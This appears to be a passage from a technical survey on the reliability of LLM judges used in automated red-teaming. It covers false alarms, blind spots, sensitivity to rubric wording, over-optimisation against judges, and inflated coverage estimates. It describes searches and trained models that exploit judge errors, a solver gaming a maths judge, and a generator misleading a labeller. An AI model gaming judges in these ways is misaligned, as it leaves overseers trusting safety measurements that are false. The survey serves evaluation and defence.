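
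- *Attack shift*: attacks can distort the target model's answers. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was 64% for one attack and 48% for a version that optimised against a judge's score. Moving the threshold for a flag can't repair a ranking that is close to random.
- *Model shift*: target models write differently. On plain requests with no added attack, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.
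- *Data shift*: some harms are harder to recognise than others. Average accuracy across all 100 requests was 57% in the text (53% in a chart's caption), and 70% on the 41 requests that the judges handled best.

The three interact, so an attack that makes one target model's answers hard to judge may not do so for another. The researchers released the 41 requests that were easiest to judge as a more reliable benchmark. However, they chose these requests by the judges' accuracy, so accuracy on new answers will probably be lower than 70%. A tester who uses only these requests also won't test the harms that are hardest to judge.

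The audit also found that false alarms inflate the measured success of attacks based on repeated sampling. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts at each request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. More attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as a real success. If one harmless answer in a thousand triggers a false alarm, independently of the others, 10,000 attempts produce at least one over 99.99% of the time. An attack that never worked would then have a reported success rate of nearly 100%.

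To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. They give the corrected rates only in charts. In their main example, on the smallest Gemma model, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. At 22% precision, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one that is truly harmful. That calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, but if one flagged answer to a request is a false alarm, the other nine may well be too.

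The correction also accounts only for safe answers flagged as harmful, not for harmful answers the judge missed. The true share of harmful answers is the flagged share times precision, divided by sensitivity, but the audit can't estimate sensitivity because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT judged safe.

### Why a good test score does not carry over

A judge with 93% agreement in its original test can perform close to chance on the outputs a search flags, because the two sets contain different mixtures of answers. Overall accuracy is the sum of w × a over all kinds of answer, where w is each kind's share of the set and a is the judge's accuracy on that kind. The figures below are invented.

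| Kind of answer | Judge's accuracy | Share of the test set | Share of a search's flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 99% | 45% | 5% |
| Full compliance | 95% | 45% | 25% |
| Borderline | 55% | 10% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | | 93% | 67% |

The judge hasn't changed, but the search has removed most of the easy cases. Similarly, *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't show that judges are near chance on everything, mainly because its sample contained only answers that had already fooled or convinced one judge. It left out the many refusals that most judges recognise easily.

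A judge's accuracy can also fall without that kind of selection. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 3.5's judgments with a person's on 855 pairs of answers from AI agents. One answer in each pair was written with stored memories of earlier tasks and the other without. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it, and its agreement with the person fell from 95% to 87%. It missed only four harmful answers without memory and two with it. A tester who validated this judge on agents without memory would have overestimated how much harm memory causes.

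Accuracy within each row of the table can also fall, as it did for some judges in *Know Thy Judge* when the style changed. A search steered by the judge can reduce accuracy further because it selects for outputs that the judge overrates.

Accuracy can be misleading even on a fixed test set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 330 answers that weren't refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successful attacks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but always answering "safe" would have been 78% accurate. The judge's other scores imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them false alarms, and missed 18 of the 73 successful attacks.

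### Rewording the standard

Judges that follow a written rubric have another source of error, which is the rubric's wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide from records of AI agents at work whether each agent had behaved safely. They kept the records fixed and reworded the rubric by changing the sentence structure, swapping synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same duties, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and level of risk.

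Language models can also change their verdict when they get exactly the same prompt twice, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this noise:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on an identical rerun

| Judge | Change on an identical rerun | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
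| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The paper gives 9.1% as the largest effect, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the exceptions moved. Its results include a larger one, 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure, although that judge often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read. Strict and lenient human labels differed on half of the records taken from the main benchmark, compared with about a tenth of the benchmark as a whole. That could exaggerate the instability, but when Weng and colleagues looked only at clear cases, the four smaller judges still had excess flips of around 3% or more.

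When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The judges were therefore responding to the rubric, and the choice of standard mattered far more than its wording. But a difference of a few percentage points is enough to reverse a close comparison between two target models, especially if the testers used different versions of a rubric. The most stable judge under one rubric was the least stable under another, so a tester can't simply look up the most stable judge.

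### Where judges do well

Judges remain attractive mainly because human ratings are so expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human ratings of 1,361 answers, about $1.84 each. Their rubric judge could score a dozen attacks on all 313 of their requests for less than $1, nearly 7,000 times cheaper per answer.

On clear cases, the better judges are also fairly accurate. In *Know Thy Judge*, WildGuard agreed with 93% of the original labels and Llama Guard with 92%. On 400 answers that included refusals in Mu's more recent comparison, JADES did best and was right 92.3% of the time, followed by StrongREJECT's rubric at 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier at 88.3%. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer addresses each. Its developers also built the dataset of 400 answers, which may have given it an advantage, but it came first on the comparison's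 other dataset too, with 95.2%.

Results are similar for agents. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested prompt injections against web agents. Reviewers read 1,584 runs without knowing which system had produced them. In 90.7% of runs, the judge agreed with the reviewers' consensus on whether the attack had succeeded.

Judges can also support comparisons when their individual verdicts are unreliable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three judges agreed with one another only moderately (κ between 0.47 and 0.66), but their averages over many answers showed broadly the same trends. Averaging cancels scattered errors, but it can't remove an error that favours one target model or one attack, such as the false alarms on agents with memory. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same target models.

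### Voting and stronger models

Taking the majority verdict of several judges improves accuracy on the kinds of output that each judge usually gets right, but reduces it on the kinds they usually get wrong. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time on some kind of output, the majority is right 21.6% of the time.

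Real judges also share many of their mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second classifier, with a different base model, for use during searches. On their labelled answers, it made 51 errors and the main classifier made 41. The two had 26 errors in common, but would have had only about four if their errors were independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings, and on several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of the four judges were right on only 17%, 23% and 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong.

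Voting should work better when judges' verdicts change with the wording. Weng and colleagues found that different judges changed their verdicts on largely different records, so a majority would often outvote the judge that changed. Disagreement between judges is also an easy way to choose which answers people should read, though it can't be used to find mistakes that all the judges make.

Requiring every check to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate each answer separately for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted an attack as successful only if all three ratings were high enough. On 600 human-labelled answers, the combined verdict was right 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, or roughly 8 false alarms and 58 misses. This method is sensible for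 a public ranking, where a false accusation is harmful, but poor for a search for unknown failures. The attacks were also fixed in advance rather than adapted to the target model, so the low false-alarm rate may not hold for a search that adapts its attacks.

Using a stronger model as the judge helps with at least one problem, sensitivity to the rubric's wording. When Weng and colleagues reworded the rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often than when they reran it with the same wording. They still classify 31% of its changed verdicts as unreasonable because the cases were clear, but these changes may be ordinary noise. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were all open models released by 2024, so its results may understate how reliable current frontier models are as judges. The judging procedure also matters. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same underlying model, and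 their F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5% on the 400 answers.

The limits of the reference labels matter more as judges get stronger. The combined judge of Timm and colleagues missed 33% of successful attacks in biology, its worst field, but the red-teamers who labelled those answers had no subject expertise. They looked for specific and internally consistent guidance but didn't verify that it was correct. A judge with more knowledge of biology might decide that an attack failed because the method in a detailed answer wouldn't work, and the audit would count that as a miss.

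## What search does to a judge's mistakes

The error rates above come from fixed sets of answers. When a judge steers a search, its mistakes also affect which answers the search produces. False alarms lead the attacker to seek out harmless answers that the judge flags, because it earns a reward for them. Harmful answers in the judge's blind spots earn no reward, so the attacker moves away from them.

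False alarms collect among the flagged answers, where a person reading them can usually see that they are harmless. A blind spot leaves almost no evidence, because the few harmful answers that remain are unflagged, and people seldom read unflagged answers.

The incentive reverses when a developer trains the target model on the judge's verdicts. Training then rewards the model for avoiding flags, so it removes the harmful answers the judge detects but does little to remove those the judge misses.

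### A worked example

The best possible attacker under a drift penalty writes each input with probability π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β), as derived earlier. Suppose the untrained attacker's inputs fall into four groups. Inputs in failure modes A and B always draw harmful answers, and other inputs never do. The judge detects A and is almost blind to B. The judge's average score for a group is also the chance that it flags an answer from that group, and β is 0.2. (All the numbers are invented.)

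| Group | Share before training | Judge's score | exp(score ÷ 0.2) | Share × factor | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode A | 1% | 0.95 | 115.6 | 1.156 | 36.7% |
| Failure mode B | 1% | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.013 | 0.4% |
| Harmless but often flagged | 5% | 0.60 | 20.1 | 1.004 | 31.9% |
| Everything else | 93% | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.978 | 31.0% |

Steering has worked in one sense, since 37% of attempts now get harmful answers, up from 2%. The judge's figure is 54%, because it also flags many harmless answers. But B gets less than half as many attempts as it did under unguided sampling.

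The judge's apparent error rates also change, although the judge stays the same. Its sensitivity rises from 50% on the untrained attacker's inputs to 94% on the trained attacker's, and its false-positive rate rises from 4% to 31%. A tester who checked the judge on a random sample of the search's results would notice the false alarms but wrongly conclude that the judge catches nearly all harm. The judge still misses the same share of B, but the search has mostly stopped trying B.

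The next table lists results for several values of β. The last column gives the score B would need for steering to increase B's share. The share increases only if exp(r_B/β) is larger than the average of exp(r/β) over the untrained attacker's inputs.

| β | A | Harmless but often flagged | B | Score B needs to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 5% | 1% | – |
| 1 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 0.99% | 0.06 |
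| 0.5 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 0.93% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 31.9% | 0.41% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 86.3% | 13.0% | 0.01% | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1 in 66 million | 0.72 |

Steering helps with A at every setting and never helps with B when the judge scores it 0.05. At scores in between, the result depends on how hard the tester optimises. If the judge gave B a score of 0.4, mild steering (β = 0.2) would raise B's share from 1% to 2.3%, but stronger steering (β = 0.1) would cut it to 0.35%. A judge that is unsure about a harm can therefore still lead the search towards it when optimisation is mild, but under strong optimisation a middling score steers the search away from the harm, as a very low score does.

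A tester can limit the damage by reserving some attempts for the untrained attacker. At β = 0.1, reserving a fifth of attempts would increase B's share about twentyfold, to 0.21%, and reduce A's from 86% to 69%. The judge would still fail to flag 19 of every 20 harmful answers from B, so somebody would have to read unflagged answers to find them.

### Rainbow Teaming's first evaluator

The false-alarm problem arose during the development of Rainbow Teaming, the archive method described earlier. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its developers, recounts this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. The first version ranked attempts by how likely a classifier judged the target model's answer to be unsafe. The search produced inputs so unlike ordinary text that they confused both the target model and the classifier.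 The classifier began to flag safe answers, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The developers then switched to comparing pairs of answers, as in the published method.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of deciding whether a new attempt should replace the stored one. In the first, the new attempt replaced the stored one if Llama Guard rated the answer it drew as more likely to be unsafe. In the second, Llama 2 70B compared the two answers directly, in both orders to cancel any preference for position. The score-based version had the higher success rate according to Llama Guard but the lower one according to GPT-4, which had no part in the search. Its attacks also looked worse when the researchers read them.

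The score-based version had a second weakness. Llama Guard's probability cannot exceed 1, and new attempts rarely replaced stored ones that already scored close to 1. The comparing judge has no such limit and kept identifying improvements after the archive was full of successful attacks.

This is good evidence that the search had exploited Llama Guard's errors, but weaker evidence that pairwise judging itself helps. The two versions used different models as well as different formats, so some of the improvement may come from Llama 2 70B being harder to fool. The final design also differs in that Samvelyan and colleagues told the judge to ignore the attacker's inputs and compare only the answers.

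That precaution also matters when a learned judge decides what counts as different, because a diversity-seeking search can exploit that judge even if it never scores harm. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that filled an archive with programming puzzles, sorted by the skills needed to solve them. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the puzzle-writing model began to add comments that described a simple script as needing advanced skills, and the labeller copied those descriptions. Most of the archive filled up, and the puzzles appeared far more varied than they were. The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

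### How far a search can push a judge

In the worked example, stronger steering eventually reduced the share of false alarms because the harmless region scored lower than A. If the judge instead gives the harmless region 0.99, the share of truly harmful answers rises to about 13% near β = 0.17 as β falls, then drops to 2.6% at β = 0.02. The average judge score rises throughout, so a tester who watched only that score would see steady progress.

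Researchers call this pattern *over-optimisation*. The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, optimised GPT-3-style models against those judges, and tracked the true score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true score closely followed

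picking the best of n answers: gain = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. By the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed its prediction with 60,000.

Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher judge scores still raises the average true score, though by less than it raises the average judge score. The true score can fall only if the judge systematically scores some answers too high, as it does in the harmless region in the example.

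Larger judges and more training data raised the peak true score. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing drift from the starting model worked much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The work is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and none was an attacker.

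Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much data a judge needs to withstand a given amount of optimisation. In their theoretical model, the gain in true score cannot exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the judge, σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

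Because of the logarithm, rarer failures require many more comparisons. If an attacker comes to write only inputs that it originally wrote with probability q, it has moved a KL divergence of log(1/q). For the data term to match that increase, M has to grow in proportion to 1/q, so a failure a thousand times rarer requires about a thousand times as many comparisons. This extrapolation from the formula is probably pessimistic, because the model assumes that the true scores of different answers are unrelated, whereas a real judge can learn from one harmful answer to recognise others.

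#### Judges of different quality

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied the same problem in a setting where the truth is easy to check. Small language models wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a frozen judge without access to the correct answer decided whether each solution was right. Like an attacker, the solver was rewarded for getting a positive verdict from the judge. The table gives results for a solver with half a billion parameters. The second column is the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The next two columns come from 200 problems kept out of training, and the last from solutions written during training.

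| Judge | Ranking accuracy at the start | Solutions accepted, start → step 150 | Solutions correct, start → step 150 | Wrong solutions accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 45% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

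The judges already accepted some wrong solutions before training, and training made such solutions more common. Across 12 combinations of solver and judge, the more accurate judges tended to be fooled less by the end of training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Results varied widely even among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong solutions they would have rejected at the start.

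As a control, Wang rewarded solvers for answers that were actually correct. The larger solver, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 percentage points, though it had not improved under any judge. The smaller solver showed no clear improvement even in the control, so its failure to improve wasn't due to the judges. However, the weaker judges do appear to have caused its steep drops in accuracy, since its accuracy barely changed in the control.

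Wang used no drift penalty, and the models were small, so an attacker with a penalty might exploit a safety judge more slowly. The examples suggest that false alarms may be harder to notice than Rainbow Teaming's strange inputs. The 7B judge accepted a fluent solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. In red-teaming, the equivalent would be detailed, confident instructions that don't work, and a reader without expertise could easily miss the flaw.

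### When the target model learns from the judge

Suppose that 10% of a target model's answers to harmful requests are harmful and the judge scores them 0.95 for harm, 1% are harmful but score only 0.05, and the remaining 89% are safe and score 0.01. The developer rewards the target model with one minus the score, at β = 0.2. By the same formula, harmful answers fall from 11% to 1% of all answers. Those the judge detects fall from 10% to about 0.1%, but those it misses fall only from 1% to 0.91%, so the missed answers rise from 9% of harmful answers to 90%.

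*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in real training runs. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only a probability that an answer is harmful. Developers can keep its confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. The researchers set the threshold at 93% confidence. A *confident miss* is a harmful answer that Jev rates as safe with at least that much confidence, so it is not sent to the stronger judge.

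In a test before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 (11%) of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and it raised no confident false alarms. Two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 29 and 33 of the harmful answers when allowed as many uncertain verdicts as Jev. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 answers that Jev had missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the mistakes were independent, each classifier would have shared about three with Jev. A stricter threshold of 99% cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge. An updated version of Jev still had 29 confident misses.

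#### The share and the amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues next trained two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with Jev's verdicts as the safety reward. They used another classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the reference for which answers were really harmful, and kept it out of the reward. The table compares answers to harmful requests in the first 50 training steps with those in steps 150 to 299. It covers the Llama runs that differed only in the form of the reward, with two random seeds each.

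| Reward from Jev | Harmful answers | Confident misses, as a share of harmful answers | Confident misses, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, seed 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes or no, seed 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes or no, seed 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

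When the reward was the probability, training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 of these runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven, but its share of the remaining harm usually rose. With a yes-or-no reward, the amount of missed harm rose significantly in both runs, which Lee and colleagues call *escape*. The final success rate of HarmBench attacks nonetheless fell from 29% to about 16%, so the training would have looked successful on that benchmark alone.

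The formula predicts the direction of this difference. A graded reward slightly penalises a harmful answer that scores 0.05, whereas a yes-or-no reward gives it the same full mark as a safe one. In the invented example, missed harm falls with the graded reward but would rise from 1% to 1.11% with a yes-or-no reward. The measured increases are far larger, so something else must contribute. One possible cause is that, with the yes-or-no reward, all the answers in 92% of groups received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those groups.

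The measured change in missed harm also depends on which judge is the reference. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the rate of missed harm barely changed with Qwen3Guard as the reference. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference, the rate doubled in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and rose less clearly in the other. Most of the answers behind that rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

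#### What people and stronger judges saw

Two people then labelled 200 answers from late in two of the probability runs. In their final labels, only 13% of the 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged were harmful. The classifiers' figures for missed harm are probably several times too high, but that overestimate doesn't account for the changes during training.

The final labels identified 10 confident misses. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge for Jev's uncertain verdicts, caught none. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. Using a frontier model as the judge would therefore have made almost no difference here, at least with the question Lee and colleagues asked.

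Ten answers are a very small sample, and the labels are unreliable. The two annotators agreed poorly (κ = 0.21) and never both called the same confident miss harmful. Some of these answers may be borderline cases where one annotator agrees with the judges and the other does not. The 267 answers in the earlier test are firmer evidence that judges share blind spots, because the labels came from an established dataset and the overlap was about five times what would be expected by chance.

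All of this training changed the target model and involved no attacker, so the results bear on red-teaming only by inference. The classifiers' shared misses matter for any search that one of them steers or scores. The training results also suggest a problem when a developer trains a target model on a judge and then red-teams it with the same judge or a similar one. Much of the remaining harm would be of the kind the judge misses, so the attacker would get little reward for finding it, and the low success rate would make the model look safer than it is. GPT-Red's reliance on programmed checks reduces this risk for some attacks, but nobody seems to have measured the combined effect of training and testing with the same learned judge.

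### Which remedies reach blind spots

*A separate scoring judge* is the most common remedy, and it works against false alarms. Scoring with GPT-4 exposed the problem with Rainbow Teaming's score-based version because GPT-4 hadn't learned Llama Guard's mistakes. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) likewise scores its attacker's final results with GPT-4o, compares the verdicts with human ones, and presents their agreement as strong evidence that the attacker learned real attacks. That conclusion is reasonable for the attacks in the results, but the comparison can't reveal attacks that the attacker abandoned because the judge that steered it missed the harm.

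A second judge helps with blind spots only if the tester also runs it on the answers that the first judge passed. In the test of 267 answers, either open classifier would have caught about half of Jev's confident misses. On the trained target model's answers, frontier models caught one in ten. Each additional judge of the same general kind will probably help less.

*Pairwise judging* avoids the ceiling on scores and seems harder to exploit. It could also help with a partial blind spot, where the judge scores a harmful answer only slightly above a refusal, because a comparison can guide the attacker even when both answers would count as safe. It doesn't help if the judge can't distinguish the two. How the attacker's reward uses the comparison also matters. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* rewards the attacker for getting the target model to treat a harmful request as harmless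 or the reverse, and a further judge checks that the attacker's rewording is faithful to the original request. It doesn't simply reward the attacker for the answers that the target model's judge ranks lowest, because that would encourage gibberish.

*Checks of concrete events* go further, because they take the learned judge out of the decision. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tests browser agents with a canary, a signal that shows whether the agent followed the planted instruction. Persuasive wording alone can't trigger a canary, but it can easily sway a language-model judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser wrapped every explanation in the judge's favoured vocabulary and raised the pass rate from 23% to 80%. A well-built check therefore removes most errors in both directions for the event it covers. It misses every other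 harm, but a tester can identify these blind spots by reading the check, which is an advantage over a learned judge. An optimiser may also find a way around the check, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports one that read the answer key.

Developers can also try to repair the judge by tuning it on human labels, but the improvement may not extend beyond the tuning examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge prompt that reached 80% agreement with people on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 52% on the full set of 54 repositories. Tuning can only correct blind spots that appear in the labelled examples, and examples from a steered search will contain few of them.

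*Human audit of unflagged answers* is the only one of these remedies that can reveal a blind spot that nobody suspected and no other judge can see. It works much better on unguided or diversity-seeking attempts than on strongly steered ones. In the worked example, a person who reads 300 random unflagged answers from the untrained attacker has a 95% chance of finding at least one from failure mode B. After steering at β = 0.1, the chance is 26%, and most of the harmful answers the person finds will be failures of the familiar kind A that the judge missed.

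The audit by Lee and colleagues would have needed much less reading if it had started with the answers on which the two judges disagreed, as suggested earlier. Of the answers that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, 13% were harmful, compared with an estimated 0.1% of those that both passed. But the reported figures imply that two of the ten confident misses were among the answers that both judges passed, which are by far the largest group.

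## How judge errors distort estimates of coverage

Better judges and human audits help testers find more failures, but they don't show how many failures there are in total. Testers usually report some kind of coverage to address this. "Coverage" has at least three meanings in this field, and the same judge error can raise one kind of coverage and lower another.

### Three quantities called coverage

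| Measure | How to calculate it | What it assumes about the possible failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cell coverage | Archive cells with a success ÷ all cells | The features that define the grid separate the failures that matter |
| Category coverage | Taxonomy categories with a success ÷ all categories | The taxonomy lists every relevant kind, and the kinds don't overlap |
| Sample coverage | Probability that the next failure belongs to a known failure mode | No list, but the tester can tell whether two failures share a mode, and future attempts resemble past ones |

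Cell coverage, category coverage and sample coverage can differ widely for the same search. Suppose a target model has ten failure modes, and one of them accounts for 91% of its harmful answers while the other nine account for 1% each. A search finds only the common one, which is one failure mode in ten and can be triggered by a single attack technique on many topics. If the search fills 30 of 100 archive cells, cell coverage is 30%. If the technique is one of 34 in a taxonomy, category coverage is 3%. Sample coverage is 91%, because the next failure will most likely come from the mode already found.

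All three figures are correct. Sample coverage is relevant to deciding whether more of the same testing is worthwhile, but it gives almost no weight to rare failures. The other two give every cell or category equal weight, however rarely anyone would encounter it.

### How safe cells come to look vulnerable

Cell coverage is very sensitive to false alarms because one flagged answer is enough to fill a cell. Take an archive of 100 cells, of which 20 are truly vulnerable. The search makes 100 attempts in each cell, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, which is lower than that of most judges described above. If its errors are independent, a safe cell escapes without a false alarm with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of safe cells appear vulnerable:

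80 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 51

If the search also finds all 20 vulnerable cells, about 71 cells in the archive are filled. Measured coverage is then about 71%, although true coverage is 20% and most of the filled cells contain nothing harmful.

The same errors barely change the attack success rate. If half of the attempts in the vulnerable cells draw harmful answers, the true success rate across all 10,000 attempts is 10%, and the rate measured with the judge is 10.9%. A tester who compared the judge's labels with human labels and found the success rate almost right could easily assume that the coverage was right too.

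More searching makes the overestimate worse. Assuming that even 10 attempts per cell find every truly vulnerable cell, the archive would show 28 vulnerable cells after 10 attempts per cell, 96 after 300, and all 100 after 1,000. To keep the expected number of falsely filled cells below one at 100 attempts per cell, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about one in 8,000.

A tester could require three flagged answers before counting a cell. That cuts the expected number of falsely filled cells from 51 to about six, but it loses real weaknesses that are rare. A cell where only 2% of attempts succeed yields fewer than three harmful answers 68% of the time, so this rule would usually leave it out even if the judge made no mistakes. Having people read the flagged answers is better, and in this example the safe cells would contain only about 80 false ones. This requires the search to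 save every flagged answer, because the one attempt stored in a vulnerable cell may be a false alarm.

#### Errors that cluster

Judges' errors are not independent of an answer's topic and style, and these features define the cells of many archives. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the harmless answers in four of the safe cells and none in the other 76. Its average false-positive rate over the safe cells is still 1%, and it raises about 80 false alarms there, as before. But these alarms fall in only four cells, so the archive shows 24 vulnerable cells instead of the earlier 71. The judge's average error rate is therefore not enough to correct an estimate of cell coverage.

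Clustered errors inflate coverage less, but they are harder to recognise. Each of the four cells holds about 20 flagged answers, so a rule that requires three flags per cell removes none of these cells.

Now suppose that the judge misses every harmful answer in one of the 20 vulnerable cells. Half of the attempts there draw harmful answers, but the cell looks safe however long the search continues. A judge that misses most harmful answers distorts cell coverage less than it distorts a success rate, as long as it catches a few in every vulnerable cell. If the judge flagged just 5% of the harmful answers in this cell, at least one flag would still appear 92% of the time, provided the search kept trying the cell.

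#### Attempts in the wrong cell

In many archives a model also decides which cell an attempt belongs to, and its errors matter even if the harm judge is perfect. In the example, the vulnerable cells produce 1,000 truly harmful answers. If the model assigns 2% of them to other cells at random, those 20 answers land in about 15 safe cells. People checking only for harm would miss these errors, because the answers really are harmful. They would have to check the category and style as well.

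| Errors in the example | Cells shown as vulnerable | Falsely shown | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% false alarms, independent | 71 | 51 | 0 |
| The same number of false alarms, in four cells | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with one vulnerable cell in a blind spot | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| Perfect harm judge, 2% of attempts in the wrong cell | 35 | 15 | 0 |

If four vulnerable cells lay in blind spots, the clustered case would show 20 cells, the correct total, but four of those shown would not be vulnerable.

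### What a high share of cells can hide

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ask what an archive would prove if its labels were right. The target of their attack is the judge itself, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution to a maths problem. A MAP-Elites search edits a correct solution so that its final answer becomes wrong, and an edit succeeds if the judge's score still goes up. A program compares the final answers with the correct ones, so the correctness labels don't come from a learned model.

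"Coverage" can mean three things that people often confuse: the share of cells in which the search tried anything, the share in which it found a success, and the share that a developer has repaired and shown to be safe. QDRT's "behaviour coverage" is apparently the first of these.

If a developer repairs a share ρ of the cells so that no failure in them is worse than some small severity ε, at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can contain anything worse. But the worst failure may be in one of the unrepaired cells, and knowing ρ alone is not enough to rule this out. The proof is an example in which the worst failure is in an unrepaired cell. Shihab and Afrin also simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities, in which every cell the search reached was repaired perfectly.

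| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity (worst before repair = 1) |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Repairing another quarter of the grid, from 55% to 82%, made no difference to the worst case.

A bound on the worst case needs information about distance. If severity can change by at most L per unit of distance between two attacks, and no possible attack is further than r from one that the developer has checked, then

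worst remaining severity ≤ ε + L·r

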